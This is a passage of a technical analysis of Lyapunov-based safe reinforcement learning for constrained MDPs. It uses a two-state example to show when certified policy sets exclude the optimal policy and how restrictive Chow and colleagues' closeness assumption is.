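It is also a contraction, if one measures errors relative to how long a run can last. Let $\rho(x)$ be the largest expected number of steps from $x$ to the end under any certified policy. After one step, the expected value of $\rho$ is at most $\rho(x) - 1$. Now suppose that $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $e\,\rho(x)$ in every state, for some number $e$. Using the minimising choice for $W$ in the calculation for $V$ as well, and then doing the same with the two functions exchanged, gives

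$$\big|T_L[V](x) - T_L[W](x)\big| \le e\,(\rho(x) - 1) \le \gamma\, e\,\rho(x), \qquad \gamma = \max_x \frac{\rho(x)-1}{\rho(x)} < 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ comes from the length of the runs and is not a discount on future costs. In the two-state example, $\rho(x_0) = 1.5$ and $\rho(x_1) = 1$, so $\gamma = 1/3$ and each application cuts the error to at most a third of its previous value.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. The fixed point of $T_L$ gives the lowest expected task cost that any certified policy can achieve from each state, and a single policy achieves it from every state. For example, with $L(x_0) = 1$ and $L(x_1) = 1/2$, the calculation gives $q = 1/2$ and then $p = 3/4$, which is the policy found earlier with a task cost of 0.75.

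Bellman's principle of optimality therefore holds within $\mathcal{F}_L$. In 2011, Chong, Miller and Adaska connected optimal policies in a CMDP with this principle by adjusting the limit as the process runs, though Chow and colleagues later believed they were the first to make the connection. $L(x)$ serves much the same purpose as the adjusted limit, but $L$ is fixed before the search for a policy begins, so a poor division of the limit among the states carries over into the result.

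### The rectangle picture

In the two-state example, the Lyapunov constraints are

$$p \le L(x_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}L(x_1), \qquad q \le L(x_1).$$

On a graph with $p$ on the horizontal axis and $q$ on the vertical, the safe policies are the points of the unit square on or below the line $p + q/2 = 1$. The certified set is a rectangle with one corner at the origin. The policy at the opposite corner has expected harm of at most $L(x_0) \le 1$, so the whole rectangle is safe.

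It makes sense to set $L(x_0) = 1$, the largest value allowed, because a lower value only shrinks the rectangle. $L(x_1)$ then determines how much of the limit to reserve for the second state.

| $L(x_1)$ | Largest $p$ | Largest $q$ | Lowest task cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If $L(x_1)$ were above 2, no action would be permitted at $x_0$, because every policy reaches $x_1$ half the time and would need a budget of more than 1. If $L(x_1)$ is exactly 2, the agent can use only half of the limit, because it cannot take the second shortcut with probability greater than one.

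As $L(x_1)$ varies, the rectangles together cover the whole safe region, because any safe policy $(p,q)$ lies in the rectangle with $L(x_0) = 1$ and $L(x_1) = q$.

The same holds in every CMDP, because each safe policy $\pi$ is certified by its own constraint value function $D_\pi$. This function is non-negative, is zero at the terminal state, satisfies the Lyapunov constraints with equality, and is at most $d_0$ at the initial state. Every safe policy therefore has a certificate, so the method is complete across all Lyapunov functions.

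This argument uses $\pi$ as its own baseline, and a Lyapunov function for a different baseline may not certify $\pi$. For example, if the baseline is $(0,1)$, then $L(x_1)$ must be at least 1 for the baseline to satisfy the constraint at $x_1$. This limits $p$ to at most $1/2$, so no Lyapunov function for this baseline certifies the optimum $(1,0)$.

No single $L$ can certify every safe policy in the example, whatever the baseline. A rectangle that contains both $(1,0)$ and $(1/2,1)$ also contains $(1,1)$, which is unsafe. A given $\mathcal{F}_L$ may therefore exclude the best safe policy, as *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) also notes.

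Similar completeness results exist for other kinds of certificate. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves one for finite Markov chains, using the probability of ever leaving a chosen set of states as part of the certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) covers rules about endless runs, such as requiring a robot to keep returning to its charger. If a policy obeys such a rule with probability one, its value function under a suitable reward contains a certificate that it does. These results make value functions, which learning algorithms already estimate, a plausible place to look for certificates. The search is still difficult in a CMDP because the value function that certifies the best policy is that policy's own.

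### What the guarantee covers

The certificate limits average harm over runs that start at $x_0$. The bound for runs that start at another state $x$ is $L(x)$, which may be higher than $d_0$.

Individual runs can still exceed the limit, but Markov's inequality gives some protection against much larger totals. If $H$ is the total harm in a run, then for any $h > 0$

$$\Pr(H \ge h) \le \frac{D_\pi(x_0)}{h} \le \frac{d_0}{h}.$$

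Runs with harm of at least $h$ contribute at least $h\Pr(H \ge h)$ to the average harm, which is at most $d_0$, so $\Pr(H \ge h) \le d_0/h$. With a limit of 5 expected obstacle hits, at most one run in ten can involve 50 hits or more. At $h = d_0$ the bound is 1, so it doesn't usefully limit how often a run goes slightly over $d_0$.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers the stricter requirement that total harm stay within the limit with probability one, even during training. In the two-state example, $L(x_0) = L(x_1) = 1$ certifies the policy $(1/2, 1)$, but the stricter requirement would exclude it because it sometimes takes both shortcuts. The optimum $(1,0)$ would pass because it does exactly one unit of harm in every run.

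For some hazards, it is natural to limit the probability of ever reaching them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a joint chance constraint and reports that most researchers have replaced it with an approximation because it is hard to solve directly. Chow and colleagues show that adding one bit $s$ to the state turns it into an ordinary limit on expected harm. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 once the agent has visited a hazard. The constraint cost is 1 when the agent is in a hazard with $s = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The total for each run is therefore 1 if the agent ever reaches a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of reaching one. The Lyapunov construction applies to the enlarged problem without further changes.

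The bit must change after the hazard's cost is counted. One formula in the paper's appendix changes it on arrival, so no hazard reached after the start would add any cost. The transition rule later in the same appendix has the correct order.

A limit on this probability gives the agent no reason to avoid further harm once it has reached a hazard. Suppose taking a shortcut is the hazard in the two-state example, and the probability of ever taking one may not exceed $1/2$. The best policy takes the first shortcut half the time. If it then reaches $x_1$, it takes the second shortcut exactly when it took the first, because a second shortcut after the first adds nothing to the probability. This policy has a task cost of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the best policy without the bit.

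Limiting the expected number of visits to a hazard also limits the probability of reaching it, since the expected number is never smaller than the probability. This constraint needs no extra memory, but it can exclude acceptable policies. The policy just described takes 0.75 shortcuts on average, so a limit of $1/2$ would rule it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) assumes that the agent can enter the costly state at most once, which makes the expected number of visits equal to the probability of a visit.

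Discounting weakens the link between harm and probability, because a late hazard counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hazard at step 100 counts for 0.37, so a discounted limit of 0.1 would allow the agent to reach it in up to 27 percent of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far the probability can exceed the limit in a run of fixed length and shows that this excess vanishes as the discount factor approaches one. A stricter limit removes the excess but makes the constraint more conservative.

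## Why a certified set can leave out the best policy

A given Lyapunov function fixes in advance how the limit is divided among the states, and the best safe policy may need a different division. In the simplest case, the Lyapunov function is the cautious baseline's harm, and it certifies only the baseline, which has a task cost of 2.5, while the best safe policy has a task cost of 0.5.

A bolder baseline does not help if $L$ is still the baseline's own harm. For a baseline $(p_B, q_B)$, the Lyapunov constraints reduce to $p \le p_B$ and $q \le q_B$. The agent may take each shortcut less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Every shortcut lowers the task cost here, so the baseline is always the best policy in its own certified set. (In a larger problem the set may contain improvements, such as a quicker route that is equally harmless.)

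$L$ therefore has to exceed $D_{\pi_B}$ somewhere, but it is hard to know where. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a certified set may not contain an optimal policy, and they describe their main contribution as a Lyapunov function whose certified set does contain one.

With $L(x_0) = 1$ and $L(x_1)$ between 0 and 1, the certified rectangle touches the line $p + q/2 = 1$, where policies reach the limit, only at its outer corner, $(1 - L(x_1)/2,\; L(x_1))$. The optimum $(1,0)$ is also on this line, so the rectangle contains it only when $L(x_1) = 0$.

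If the certified set narrowly misses the optimal policy, its best policy is only slightly worse. Half the runs reach $x_1$, so reserving $\delta$ units of harm there leaves $\delta/2$ less for $x_0$. This raises the task cost by $\delta$ at $x_0$ and lowers it by $\delta/2$ at $x_1$, a net increase of $\delta/2$. With $L(x_1) = 0.02$, the best certified policy has a task cost of 0.51 instead of 0.5.

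### The right division depends on the task cost

The conditions that define a Lyapunov function involve the harm, the transition probabilities, the limit and the baseline, but not the task cost. Yet the task cost determines which Lyapunov function to use, as we can see by changing the cost of the detour at $x_1$ in the example. That detour normally costs 1, so a shortcut there saves 1 per unit of harm, compared with 2 at $x_0$. The table gives the lowest task cost in the certified set when the detour costs 1, 2 or 5, with $L(x_0) = 1$ throughout.

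| $L(x_1)$ | Detour at $x_1$ costs 1 | Costs 2 | Costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.5** | **1** | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | **1** | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bold entries equal the cost of the best safe policy. When the detour costs 5, a unit of harm saves more at $x_1$ than in the other state, so the optimum moves to $(1/2, 1)$ and the right value is $L(x_1) = 1$. When the detour costs 2, a unit of harm saves the same amount in both states, so every policy on the line is optimal and any $L(x_1)$ from 0 to 1 works.

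A formula that computes $L$ from the harm, the transition probabilities, the limit and a fixed baseline gives the same $L$ in all three columns. No single $L$ admits the optimal policy in both the first and last columns, so every such formula excludes the optimal policy in at least one of these problems.

### Only one function certifies a policy that uses the whole limit

The same thing happens in every CMDP, and the proof is short. Suppose the limit binds, so that $D_{\pi^*}(x_0) = d_0$, and suppose some Lyapunov function $L$ certifies $\pi^*$. Let

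$$g(x) = L(x) - D_{\pi^*}(x).$$

This is the surplus in each state: the budget that $L$ provides beyond the harm $\pi^*$ will do from there. It has three properties.

1. The surplus is never negative, because $L$ is an upper bound on the harm of every policy it certifies.
2. The surplus at the start is zero. $L(x_0)$ is at most $d_0$, and $D_{\pi^*}(x_0)$ equals $d_0$, so $g(x_0) \le 0$.
3. The expected surplus does not grow. The Lyapunov constraint gives $T_{\pi^*,d}[L](x) \le L(x)$, while $T_{\pi^*,d}[D_{\pi^*}](x) = D_{\pi^*}(x)$. Subtracting the equality from the inequality cancels the immediate harm and leaves

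$$\sum_a \pi^*(a|x)\sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,g(x') \;\le\; g(x).$$

At $x_0$ the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is an average of non-negative numbers, so $g$ must be zero in every state that $\pi^*$ can reach in one step. The same reasoning applies to those states and then to their successors. Hence

$$L(x) = D_{\pi^*}(x) \quad\text{in every state that } \pi^* \text{ reaches from } x_0.$$

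A surplus in one branch would require a deficit in another, and a deficit would break the guarantee that $L$ bounds the harm.

The result also follows from the inequality behind the bound on state probabilities in *SCPO*. Under that inequality, the expected harm so far plus the expected value of $L$ at the next state is at most $L(x_0)$. If the policy's expected total harm equals the limit, that expected value is at most the expected harm still to come. But in every state, $L$ is at least the expected harm still to come from that state, so the two must be equal in every state the policy can reach.

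$L$ is less constrained in states that $\pi^*$ never reaches. If the shortcut at $x_0$ always ended the run, the optimum $(1,0)$ would never visit $x_1$, so a positive $L(x_1)$ would not exclude it from the certified set.

The proof does not depend on $\pi^*$ being optimal, so it holds for any policy that uses the whole limit. Two such policies can share a Lyapunov function only if the function equals each policy's constraint value in every state that policy reaches, so their expected future harm must be the same in every state that both reach. In the two-state example, a policy on the line has $D_\pi(x_1) = q$, and $q$ is different at each point on the line, so no two of these policies share a certificate.

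This can trap an agent whose baseline policy uses up the limit on harm inefficiently. The policy $(1/2, 1)$ is safe and has a cost of 1. When it is the baseline, the only Lyapunov function is its own constraint value function, and no policy in the certified set has a lower cost. The optimal policy has half the cost and the same expected harm, but the agent cannot move to it, or even part of the way towards it, without leaving the certified set.

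### Finding the function means solving the problem

When the limit binds, the certified set includes the optimal policy $\pi^*$ only if $L$ equals $D_{\pi^*}$ along that policy's path. Chow and colleagues say it is generally unclear how to construct such a function without knowing $\pi^*$ in advance. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* describes the task as "generally not possible".

For a small problem with known transition probabilities, we can find a Lyapunov function that certifies an optimal policy $\pi^*$ by solving a linear program for $\pi^*$ and then evaluating that policy to get $D_{\pi^*}$. Conversely, if we already had $D_{\pi^*}$, we could set $L = D_{\pi^*}$ and recover an optimal policy by dynamic programming inside the certified set. Finding $D_{\pi^*}$ is therefore about as hard as finding $\pi^*$, so the Lyapunov function saves no work if the aim is the exact optimum.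 Its practical value has to come from finding good policies with an imperfect $L$, or from keeping an agent safe while it learns.

If several policies are optimal, $L$ needs to match only one of them, so a range of values works when the detour at $x_1$ costs 2.

### Some baselines rule out the optimum

The 2018 construction also requires $L$ to certify the baseline, which narrows the choice further. A function that certifies the baseline satisfies $D_{\pi_B}(x) \le L(x)$ everywhere. If it also certifies an optimal policy that uses the whole limit, then $L = D_{\pi^*}$ along that policy's path. Both can hold only if

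$$D_{\pi_B}(x) \le D_{\pi^*}(x) \quad\text{in every state that } \pi^* \text{ reaches}.$$

A baseline can be safer than the optimum overall and still fail this test in one state. The baseline $(0,1)$ fails at $x_1$, where it causes one unit of harm and the optimum causes none. The best policy that any Lyapunov function for this baseline certifies is $(1/2,1)$, which has twice the cost of the optimum.

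A certified set can also exclude the optimum when the baseline is close to it. The baseline $(0.98, 0.02)$ differs from the optimum by only 0.02 in each probability and leaves 0.01 of the limit unused. But it takes the shortcut at $x_1$ slightly too often, so $L(x_1)$ must be at least 0.02, which excludes the optimum. The loss is small here, because the best remaining policy has a cost of 0.51.

The safest possible baseline passes the test above, since it does no more harm than $\pi^*$ from any state. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because $L$ must also cover a step in which the agent follows the baseline and lands in a state from which $\pi^*$ would go on to do a great deal of harm.

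The following problem keeps the two states but changes the costs and transitions. The limit is 2.

| State | Action | Task cost | Harm | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | detour | 0 | 0 | $x_1$ |
| $x_0$ | shortcut | 4 | 1 | the end |
| $x_1$ | detour | 10 | 0 | the end |
| $x_1$ | shortcut | 0 | 5 | the end |

The best safe policy takes the shortcut at $x_0$ three quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter it goes to $x_1$ and takes the shortcut there. Its task cost is 3 and its expected harm is $3/4 + 5/4 = 2$. Any function that certifies this policy must have $L(x_0) = 2$ and $L(x_1) = 5$.

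The safest baseline takes both detours and does no harm. Because it always moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$, its Lyapunov constraint at $x_0$ requires $L(x_1) \le L(x_0) \le 2$. No Lyapunov function for this baseline certifies the optimum. The best policy that such a function can certify takes the shortcut at $x_0$ every time, has a cost of 4, and leaves half the limit unused.

If the agent adopts that policy as its new baseline, $L(x_1) = 5$ becomes permissible, because the new baseline never visits $x_1$. A second round could then reach the optimum, provided that something led the agent to choose that value. When $\pi^*$ reaches every state, the exact condition on the baseline is

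$$T_{\pi_B,d}[D_{\pi^*}](x) \le D_{\pi^*}(x) \quad\text{in every state except the end.}$$

Following the baseline policy for one step and the optimal policy afterwards must cause no more expected harm than following the optimal policy throughout. Checking this condition also requires knowing the optimal policy.

### Other local rules

One response is to loosen the inequality. For problems in which every action has a certain outcome, *SCPO* keeps $L = D_{\pi_B}$ but replaces the Lyapunov constraint with

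$$T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \le \max\{d_0,\, L(x)\}.$$

*SCPO* argues that, under the 2018 paper's assumptions, this larger set contains an optimal policy, one that follows the optimum along its path and the baseline elsewhere. It suggests searching the larger set instead, since doing so needs no auxiliary cost.

The larger set does not keep the agent safe. Suppose $x_0$ always leads to $x_1$ in the original two-state example, with the cautious baseline and a limit of 1. Each shortcut does one unit of harm, and the baseline does none afterwards, so the looser rule permits both. Together they do two units. The search would pick exactly this policy, because it has the lowest task cost. (*SCPO* also assumes that a problem with certain outcomes has a deterministic optimal policy. Under a limit on expected harm this can fail. With a limit of 1.5, the best policy in this variant takes the second shortcut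 half the time.)

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid dividing the limit in advance. In each state, they add the expected harm so far, given that the agent has reached that state, to the expected harm still to come, and require that the sum not exceed $d_0$. They estimate the harm so far with a "backward" value function, defined for the process run in reverse.

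In the two-state example, harm depends on the action, and the adapted rule at $x_1$ is $p + q \le 1$. The optimum $(1,0)$ satisfies this rule. But if the detour at $x_1$ costs 5, the optimum becomes $(1/2,1)$, which violates it. Under this policy, runs that reach $x_1$ do 1.5 units of harm on average, and runs that end early do 0.5. The original limit lets the two groups balance out, but the local rule applies only to runs that reach $x_1$. The best policy that satisfies the local rule is $(0,1)$, which has a cost of 2 instead of 1.

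Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are generally stricter than the original limit and that the final policy may be suboptimal, but they do not say how far from optimal it could be. Their safety theorem also requires small policy updates, with the permitted size proportional to the unused part of the limit. Once a policy uses the whole limit, the theorem allows no change, which resembles the trap at $(1/2,1)$.

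### When the optimum leaves part of the limit unused

The uniqueness argument requires the surplus at the start to be zero. If an optimal safe policy has $D_{\pi^*}(x_0) < d_0$, other certificates can exist. Such a policy exists only in problems where the limit does not change the lowest achievable task cost.

The proof uses the expected visit counts $\rho(x,a)$. A weighted average of two policies' counts still balances arrivals and departures in every state. Its task cost and harm are the same weighted averages of the two policies' task costs and harms, because both totals are linear in the counts.

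Suppose $\pi^*$ leaves part of the limit unused, but some unsafe policy $\pi'$ has a lower task cost. Give the counts of $\pi'$ a small weight $\alpha$ and those of $\pi^*$ the weight $1-\alpha$. The result has a lower task cost than $\pi^*$, and its harm stays within the limit if

$$\alpha \le \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi^*}(x_0)}{D_{\pi'}(x_0) - D_{\pi^*}(x_0)}.$$

Some stationary policy has these mixed counts, so that policy is safe and better than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ is optimal. So no such $\pi'$ exists, and $\pi^*$ is optimal even without the limit.

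With a limit of 1.25 in the original example, the policy $(1,0)$ leaves 0.25 of it unused. Mixing it equally with the unsafe policy $(1,1)$ gives $(1, 1/2)$, which uses the whole limit and lowers the cost from 0.5 to 0.25.

The proof depends on averaging counts rather than action probabilities. In the earlier variant where the detour at $x_0$ ends the run, averaging the action probabilities of $(1,0)$ and $(2/3,1)$ broke the limit of 1. Averaging their counts gives $(5/6, 2/5)$, because the second policy reaches $x_1$ less often and so its action probability there gets less weight. The resulting policy meets the limit exactly.

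The Lagrangian view leads to the same conclusion. Chong and colleagues give conditions under which the solution to a constrained problem also solves an unconstrained one, where a multiplier weights the constraint cost. When the solution's constraint cost is below the limit, the multiplier is zero and only the task cost remains.

So if every policy with the lowest unrestricted task cost is unsafe, every optimal safe policy reaches the safety limit exactly. The strict requirement $L = D_{\pi^*}$ therefore applies whenever the safety constraint raises the lowest achievable task cost.

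In the remaining problems, the choice of $L$ is more forgiving. Let $s = d_0 - D_{\pi^*}(x_0)$ be the part of the limit that the optimum leaves unused. The surplus $g$ starts at no more than $s$, and its expected value never grows, so at any time $t$

$$\Pr(X_t = x)\,g(x) \le s.$$

The more often the optimum visits a state, the less $L$ can exceed the optimum's harm there. With a limit of 2 in the original example, the optimum takes both shortcuts and does 1.5 units of expected harm, which leaves $s = 0.5$. It reaches $x_1$ half the time, so $L(x_1)$ may exceed the optimum's harm there by at most 1. With $L(x_0) = 2$, every value of $L(x_1)$ from 1 to 2 certifies the optimum.

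A poor choice of $L$ can still exclude the best policy. With $L(x_1) = 1/2$, the agent can take the second shortcut at most half the time, even though the limit would allow it every time. If the limit is exactly 1.5, the interval shrinks to the single value $L(x_1) = 1$. The optimum then uses the whole limit, although removing the limit would not change the optimum.

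## The auxiliary cost and the claim of optimality without loss

A Lyapunov function can certify policies bolder than the baseline only if it exceeds the baseline's own harm in some state. Chow and colleagues raise it by charging the baseline for harm that it does not do. They add an auxiliary cost $\epsilon(x)$ to the constraint cost in each state and define $L_\epsilon$ as the baseline's expected total of the two:

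$$L_\epsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(d(X_t,A_t) + \epsilon(X_t)\big)\,\Big|\,X_0 = x,\ \pi_B\Big].$$

Here $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the run ends, and $L_\epsilon$ is zero at the end state. Chow and colleagues prove that a particular choice of $\epsilon$ puts an optimal policy in the certified set if the baseline is close enough to that policy. The proof is correct, but when the limit binds, the baseline meets this condition only if it is identical to the optimal policy.

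### Spending the slack

Separating the first step from the rest of the run gives

$$L_\epsilon(x) = T_{\pi_B,d}[L_\epsilon](x) + \epsilon(x).$$

If $\epsilon$ is never negative, then $T_{\pi_B,d}[L_\epsilon](x) \le L_\epsilon(x)$ in every state, so the baseline satisfies all the Lyapunov constraints. The budget at the start must also stay within the limit. Since $L_\epsilon(x_0)$ is the baseline's harm plus its expected total auxiliary cost, this requires

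$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\epsilon(X_t)\,\Big|\,x_0,\ \pi_B\Big] \le d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

The right-hand side is the slack, the part of the limit that the baseline leaves unused. Choosing $\epsilon$ therefore means deciding how to allocate the slack across the states.

To see what a state gains from its share, recall that $Q_L(x,a)$ is the harm an action does now plus the average budget it requires afterwards. The baseline's average score in state $x$ is $L_\epsilon(x) - \epsilon(x)$, so another policy $\pi$ satisfies the Lyapunov constraint exactly when

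$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_{L_\epsilon}(x,a) \le \epsilon(x).$$

In state $x$, the new policy's score can exceed the baseline's by at most $\epsilon(x)$, so it cannot be higher when $\epsilon(x) = 0$.

In the two-state example with a baseline $(p_B, q_B)$, the conditions become

$$p \le p_B + \epsilon(x_0), \qquad q \le q_B + \epsilon(x_1), \qquad \epsilon(x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon(x_1) \le d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

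The auxiliary cost is the extra probability with which the agent may take each shortcut. The cautious baseline $(0,0)$ has a slack of 1. Using all of it at $x_0$, with $\epsilon = (1,0)$, admits the optimum. Using half of it at each state, with $\epsilon = (1/2, 1)$, instead admits the policy $(1/2,1)$, which has twice the optimum's task cost.

Searching for $\epsilon$ rather than $L$ excludes no Lyapunov function of the baseline. For any such function $L$, let $\epsilon = L - T_{\pi_B,d}[L]$. This difference is non-negative by the definition of a Lyapunov function, and it gives $L_\epsilon = L$.

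### The cost that reproduces the optimum's harm

If the limit binds, a certificate for an optimal policy $\pi^*$ must equal $D_{\pi^*}$ along that policy's path. Putting $D_{\pi^*}$ in place of $L_\epsilon$ in the one-step identity and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon(x) = D_{\pi^*}(x) - T_{\pi_B,d}[D_{\pi^*}](x).$$

With this auxiliary cost, $D_{\pi^*}$ satisfies the identity. No other function does, because the Bellman operator has a single fixed point, so $L_\epsilon = D_{\pi^*}$. This is Lemma 1 of Chow and colleagues.

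In this formula, the auxiliary cost at $x$ is the extra harm from following the optimal policy throughout, compared with following the baseline for one step and the optimal policy afterwards. For the cautious baseline in the two-state example, following $\pi^* = (1,0)$ from $x_0$ does one unit of harm, while taking the detour first and then following $\pi^*$ does none. The two policies agree at $x_1$, so there is no extra harm there. Hence $\epsilon = (1,0)$, as found above.

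Chow and colleagues attach harm to states, so the immediate harm cancels and their cost involves only the later harm:

$$\epsilon(x) = \sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,D_{\pi^*}(x').$$

The preprint's appendix mistakenly has $\pi_B - \pi^*$ instead of $\pi^* - \pi_B$ where it relates the inverse matrices that count each policy's visits to the states. In the two-state example, the reversed sign would give $\epsilon = (-1,0)$ and $L_\epsilon(x_0) = -1$, although harm cannot be negative. The error does not affect the later argument, which uses only the equality $L_\epsilon = D_{\pi^*}$ and a bound on the size of $\epsilon$ that is the same for either sign.

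A more serious problem is that the correct $\epsilon$ can also be negative. Chow and colleagues introduce the lemma by claiming that one can always turn $D_{\pi^*}$ into a Lyapunov function for the baseline. Their proof shows that $D_{\pi^*}$ respects the limit at the start and satisfies the Lyapunov constraints for $\pi^*$, but not that it satisfies them for $\pi_B$. Wherever $\epsilon(x) < 0$, the one-step identity gives $T_{\pi_B,d}[L_\epsilon](x) > L_\epsilon(x)$, so the baseline violates the Lyapunov constraint at $x$.

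For example, the baseline $(0,1)$ has $\epsilon = (1,-1)$. It always takes the second shortcut, whereas the optimum never does, and no non-negative cost can account for this difference. Even the safest baseline can require a negative cost. In the earlier problem with a limit of 2, the optimum's expected harm is 2 from $x_0$ and 5 from $x_1$, and the safest baseline always moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The lemma therefore requires $\epsilon(x_0) = 2 - 5 = -3$.

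In such cases $L_\epsilon$ does not certify the baseline, though it still certifies $\pi^*$, because $D_{\pi^*}$ is always a certificate for its own policy. The lemma holds in full only when $\epsilon \ge 0$ in every state, which is the condition on the baseline derived in the previous section.

### A bound in place of the unknown cost

Computing this $\epsilon$ requires $D_{\pi^*}$ and therefore, in general, the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that depends on how far apart the two policies are. They measure the distance in each state by the total variation

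$$D_{TV}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\big|\pi^*(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big|,$$

which is the amount of probability one would have to move from some actions to others to turn one policy into the other. It is 0 if the policies agree in that state and 1 if they have no action in common.

Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest possible harm in one step. A run lasts at most $\bar T$ steps, so the choice of an action can make a difference of at most $\bar T D_{\max}$ to the harm that follows. Moving a probability of $D_{TV}(x)$ from some actions to others therefore changes the expected harm by at most $\bar T D_{\max} D_{TV}(x)$. The bound that Chow and colleagues use is twice as large:

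$$\epsilon^*(x) = 2\,\bar T D_{\max}\,D_{TV}(x).$$

They bound the sum action by action and take absolute values, so they count any probability moved from one action to another twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. This produces the factor of 2.

They then propose $L_{\epsilon^*}$ as the Lyapunov function. Since $\epsilon^*$ is never negative, the baseline satisfies the Lyapunov constraints, even in problems where it would violate them under the lemma's own $\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon^*$ is at least as large as $\epsilon$, $L_{\epsilon^*}$ is also at least as large as $D_{\pi^*}$ in every state. This is meant to provide enough budget in every state for whatever the unknown optimal policy might do.

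However, a larger budget also raises $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0)$, which must not exceed $d_0$. A larger $L$ may still exclude $\pi^*$, because the Lyapunov constraint at the current state becomes harder to satisfy if the budget rises more at the next states than at the current one.

### Assumption 1 and the two theorems

Chow and colleagues deal with both difficulties by assuming that the baseline is close to the optimum. Let $\bar D$ be the largest expected harm of any policy from any state. Their Assumption 1 is

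$$\max_x\,\epsilon^*(x) \;\le\; \min\left\{\frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\bar T},\;\; D_{\max}\,\frac{\bar T D_{\max} - \bar D}{\bar T D_{\max} + \bar D}\right\}.$$

Theorem 1 states that under this assumption $L_{\epsilon^*}$ is a Lyapunov function for the baseline and its certified set contains an optimal policy.

The slack term in the assumption ensures that $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0) \le d_0$ at the start state $x_0$. A run has at most $\bar T$ steps, so the expected total of $\epsilon^*$ is at most $\bar T$ times the maximum of $\epsilon^*$. By the assumption, this product is at most the slack.

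The other term ensures that $\pi^*$ satisfies the Lyapunov constraints. As in the uniqueness argument, consider the surplus

$$g(x) = L_{\epsilon^*}(x) - D_{\pi^*}(x),$$

which must not grow in expectation when the agent follows $\pi^*$. By Lemma 1, $g$ is the baseline's expected total of $\epsilon^* - \epsilon$. When the agent follows the baseline, the surplus therefore falls by $\epsilon^*(x) - \epsilon(x)$ on average at each step. Switching to $\pi^*$ for that step can raise the expected next surplus, but the increase is small if the policies are similar.

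Write $M$ for the largest value of $D_{TV}(x)$ over all states. The appendix of the preprint compares two estimates:

- The fall under the baseline is at least $2(\bar T D_{\max} - \bar D)\,D_{TV}(x)$.
- The increase from switching is at most $2D_{TV}(x)$ times the largest surplus, and the largest surplus is at most $2\bar T(\bar T D_{\max} + \bar D)M$.

The factor $D_{TV}(x)$ appears in both estimates and cancels. The fall is large enough to cover the increase if

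$$M \le \frac{1}{2\bar T}\cdot\frac{\bar T D_{\max} - \bar D}{\bar T D_{\max} + \bar D},$$

which is the remaining term of the assumption in another form. The surplus then does not grow under $\pi^*$, so $L_{\epsilon^*}$ certifies $\pi^*$.

Theorem 2 states that, under the same assumption, the safe Bellman operator for $L_{\epsilon^*}$ solves the CMDP. The operator's fixed point at $x_0$ is the lowest task cost of any policy in the certified set. Every policy in that set is safe and $\pi^*$ belongs to it, so this value is also the lowest task cost of any safe policy.

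This second proof works for any Lyapunov function whose certified set contains an optimal policy. It does not help find such a function, so the claim of optimality depends on Theorem 1 and its assumption.

### How close the baseline has to be

The slack term requires

$$M \le \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{2\,\bar T^2 D_{\max}}.$$

One factor of $\bar T$ comes from the harm that may follow a single change of action, and the other comes from summing the auxiliary cost over a run. Doubling the time-out therefore divides the permitted distance by four.

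On the grid that Chow and colleagues used, with its limit of 5 expected hits and time-out of 200 steps, even a baseline that never touches an obstacle has a slack of only 5, so the assumption allows

$$M \le \frac{5}{2 \times 200^2} = \frac{5}{80{,}000} = 0.00625\%.$$

In every state of the grid, the baseline and the optimum may differ by at most one part in 16,000. Even if the time-out were 48 steps, the length of the longest direct trip, the allowed difference would be only 0.11 percent.

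In any state, two deterministic policies either choose the same action or differ by 100 percent. The grid-planning tests start from the policy that minimises harm, which can be deterministic, and an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. So the cautious baseline would have to choose the same action as the optimal policy in every other state to satisfy the assumption. In the learning experiments, Chow and colleagues start from a randomised baseline to make the task harder, which makes such agreement even less plausible.

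The other term can be just as demanding. It caps the distance at $1/(2\bar T)$, which is 0.25 percent on the grid, and the cap is lower when some policy can do a lot of harm. An agent on the grid could hit an obstacle on almost every step by moving back and forth between two neighbouring obstacles. If this gave $\bar D = 190$, the permitted distance would be about 0.0064 percent. If some policy could do the maximum harm on every step of a full-length run, the term would be zero, and the baseline would have to equal the optimum even under a generous limit.

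### When the limit binds, the baseline must already be optimal

These figures suggest that the theorem applies only in a small neighbourhood of the optimum. When the limit binds, that neighbourhood contains only the optimum itself, because a baseline close to the optimum also has little slack, and so the permitted distance shrinks as the baseline approaches the optimum.

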